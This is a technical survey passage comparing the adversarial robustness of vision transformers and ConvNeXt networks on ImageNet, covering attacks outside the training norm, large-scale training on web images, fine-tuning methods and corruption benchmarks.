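The robust accuracy of ViT-B varies widely with the training method. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it for only ten epochs with a five-step attack. It reached 28.81% under AutoAttack with the usual method and 34.62% with theirs. Singh and colleagues reached 50.02% in 50 epochs with a patch stem, and they cite another project that reached 53.50% in 300 epochs. These results span almost 25 points, although the researchers may have tested on different validation images.

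### Attacks outside the training threat model

A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks may still be vulnerable to changes measured in other norms. Singh and colleagues tested two:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\le 2, \qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|\le 75$$

Here δ is the change to the image, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ1 attacker could change 75 of the 150,528 values by their full range and leave the rest unchanged.

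The table gives AutoAttack accuracy under all three norms. The small networks were trained for 300 epochs, the medium ones for 50 and the large ones for 250, all against two-step ℓ∞ attacks.

| Network | Weights | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22M | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, conv. stem | 23M | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
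| ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | 29M | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-M, conv. stem | 40M | 72.4% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 28.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S, conv. stem | 50M | 74.1% | 52.4% | 50.9% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B, conv. stem | 87M | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 89M | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

At every size, ConvNeXt was more robust to the ℓ∞ attack used in training, while ViT was more robust to the ℓ1 attack. The difference is largest for the big networks, where the ViT scored 1.5 points lower under ℓ∞ but 7 points higher under ℓ2 and almost 9 points higher under ℓ1. A benchmark that tests only ℓ∞ attacks would rank the big ConvNeXt above the big ViT, even though the ViT is more robust to sparse changes.

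On the small networks, the convolutional stem raised ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy by 10 to 13 points, far more than it raised ℓ∞ accuracy. Singh and colleagues don't know why. The effect was much weaker on larger networks. In 50-epoch runs of ConvNeXt-B, the stem added 1.5 points to ℓ2 accuracy and 1.1 to ℓ1 accuracy, and on ViT-B it lowered ℓ1 accuracy by about two points. The overlapping convolutions may mostly provide something that large networks learn without them.

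Image size complicates these comparisons. Networks trained at 224 pixels were most robust when tested at 256 or 288. The robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with the new stem rose from 56.1% to 57.3% at 256 pixels, even though the ℓ∞ attacker had more values to change. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, a fixed bound permits only a weaker attack as the image grows, because the same visible change has a larger norm when spread over more pixels. The weaker attack may explain much of any gain in these norms at higher resolution.

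A model that is robust at one perturbation bound is also a useful starting point for training at a larger one. Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-B with the new stem, already robust at 4/255, and trained it for 25 more epochs at 8/255. It reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for an XCiT-L12 trained from random weights for 110 epochs at 8/255.

### Giant transformers and web images

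Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained transformers with up to a billion weights on over a billion images. They kept the computation manageable by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then training briefly on full-size images with a stronger attack.

They first tested the idea on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet alone, measuring robustness as accuracy under PGD-20. Training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5%. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter and still gave 52.5%. Hiding 75% of the patches at random saved as much computation but gave only 46.5%, probably because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one took twice the computation by their count and brought no gain.

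After training on 112-pixel images, the network reached only 39.3% when tested at full size. The second stage, a further 20 epochs at 224 pixels with three-step attacks, added 13.2 points.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the researchers used a text encoder from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. The training step works like this:

1. The text encoder turns each caption in the batch into a vector. Its own weights never change.
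2. The vision transformer turns each image into a vector of the same length.
3. The loss is low when each image's vector is closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions.
4. The attack alters the images to raise this loss, and training then adjusts the vision transformer to lower it.

The next table separates some of the gains. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Every run also used the standard ImageNet set. The compute column is in the researchers' own units and is useful only for comparing rows.

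| Network | Additional data | Images processed in the first stage | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
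| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H more than tripled the computation but added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same replacement added 2.2 points. Training ViT-L on more varied images added 1.4 points without increasing the total number of images processed, and tripling the length of the first training stage added another 2.2 points.

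Training ViT-H on ImageNet-21K and ViT-L on LAION-400M took similar amounts of compute, and ViT-L, the smaller network with more data, was 1.7 points more robust. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling laws, in which the network and the dataset should grow together. However, the datasets also differed in their kinds of images and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

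Singh and colleagues found that starting adversarial training from a network with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21K was no better than starting from one pre-trained on ImageNet alone. Adversarial training probably has to use the additional images itself to benefit from them.

The ranking of ConvNeXts and ViTs also changed with scale. Under the same two-stage recipe on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% and ViT-B/16 reached 52.5%. With LAION-400M and the next larger models, ViT-L/16 reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L reached 58.5%. This may be because transformers learn more from large datasets, but Wang, Li and colleagues developed the recipe on ViTs, and low-resolution training may suit ConvNeXts less well. They couldn't test Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, because 112-pixel images became smaller than the windows in its last stage.

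### The most robust ImageNet networks

The table lists the leading networks in the 2024 comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, which used the 5,000 ImageNet test images selected by RobustBench. Where the table gives two numbers of attack steps, the first is for the low-resolution stage. The FLOPs are recalculated here with the convention used for CIFAR-10 and exclude the text encoder and any clean pre-training.

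| Network | Training data | Attack steps | FLOPs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14 | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 2, then 3 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 2, then 3 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, conv. stem, tested at 320 pixels | ImageNet | 3 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 78.2% | 59.4% |
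| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 78.0% | 58.5% |

The ViT-g/14 run took about twice as much computation as the run behind the CIFAR-10 record. The published figure of 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs makes it look smaller because it counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation and an ordinary training step as a single forward pass. (The published weight count for ViT-H/14, 304 million, is probably a mistake. Its computation fits a network of about 630 million.)

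The first stage uses 84-pixel images, which ViT-g/14 processes as 36 patches, compared with 256 for a 224-pixel image. It also uses two attack steps instead of three, so each image takes about a ninth of the computation. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation. That estimate is consistent with a full resolution of 336 pixels, the size they used at the very end of training. At 224 pixels, the factor would be between eight and nine.

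Network size explains little of the 11.4-point lead over Swin-L. Going from ViT-H to ViT-g added 1.2 points, whereas ViT-H gained 13.3 points under PGD-20 when it was trained for much longer and with DataComp-1B rather than ImageNet alone. The same project trained Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet alone, with the same training length and number of attack steps, and they differ by 1.1 points.

The large ViTs also led under the other two norms, with ViT-g/14 reaching 70.4% under ℓ2 and 46.7% under ℓ1. The fairest earlier comparison is the ConvNeXt-L tested at 320 pixels, which reached 56.2% and 33.8%. The same ConvNeXt-L reached 47.0% and 22.2% at 224 pixels, so comparing across image sizes could exaggerate the gain by around ten points.

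*Double Visual Defense* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used a similar schedule to train a robust CLIP model on DataComp-1B. The three stages used image resolutions of 112, 224 and 336 pixels, with two, three and four attack steps respectively. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested the large ViTs as image encoders for multimodal language models.

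### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Many researchers who cannot train on billions of attacked images can still adapt an existing network to a small dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways of doing this on six datasets. It covers 40 pre-trained networks with 5 million to 90 million weights, two losses (the original and TRADES), and three fine-tuning methods, which makes 1,440 configurations across the six datasets. All of them used ten-step ℓ∞ attacks in training. The tests covered clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions such as blur and noise.

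The three methods were updating all the weights for 50 epochs, updating them all for 5 epochs, and updating only the final layer for 50 epochs. Updating only the final layer saves little computation because every attack step still has to pass through the whole network. By the count used here, it takes about 21 forward passes per image with the original loss, compared with 23 for updating all the weights. Cutting the epochs from 50 to 5 saves 90% of the computation.

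Updating all the weights for 50 epochs generally worked best. With that much training, networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets did best. When training was short or limited to the final layer, networks with adversarial pre-training did clearly better, presumably because a short run has little time to build robustness. The advantage of adversarial pre-training grew little with network size.

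Convolutional networks did better overall than attention-based ones, and hybrids of the two were promising. TRADES beat the original loss, especially on large networks. The result for convolutional networks is compatible with the success of giant ViTs on web data, because the networks compared had at most 90 million weights and were fine-tuned on small datasets. The average over five tests also covers more than ℓ∞ robustness, so a convolutional network could have the highest average without being the best under AutoAttack.

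### Corruptions and worst-case attacks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models on corruptions, masks and changes of style. Despite the paper's title, none of these tests searches for the worst permitted change to an image, as PGD does.

The results show that the choice of training data affects how often models fail on corrupted images. Three CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design had average failure rates of 21.7%, 22.0% and 24.9% on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. The model trained on DataComp-1B had the lowest rate, although the DFN-2B dataset is larger. With a smaller CLIP design, the failure rate was 35.6% for the model trained on OpenAI's dataset and 38.4% for the one trained on LAION-400M.

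These figures can't be used to predict ℓ∞ robustness. Bai and colleagues found that an ordinary DeiT-S did almost ten points better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but both had an accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack with a bound of 4/255.
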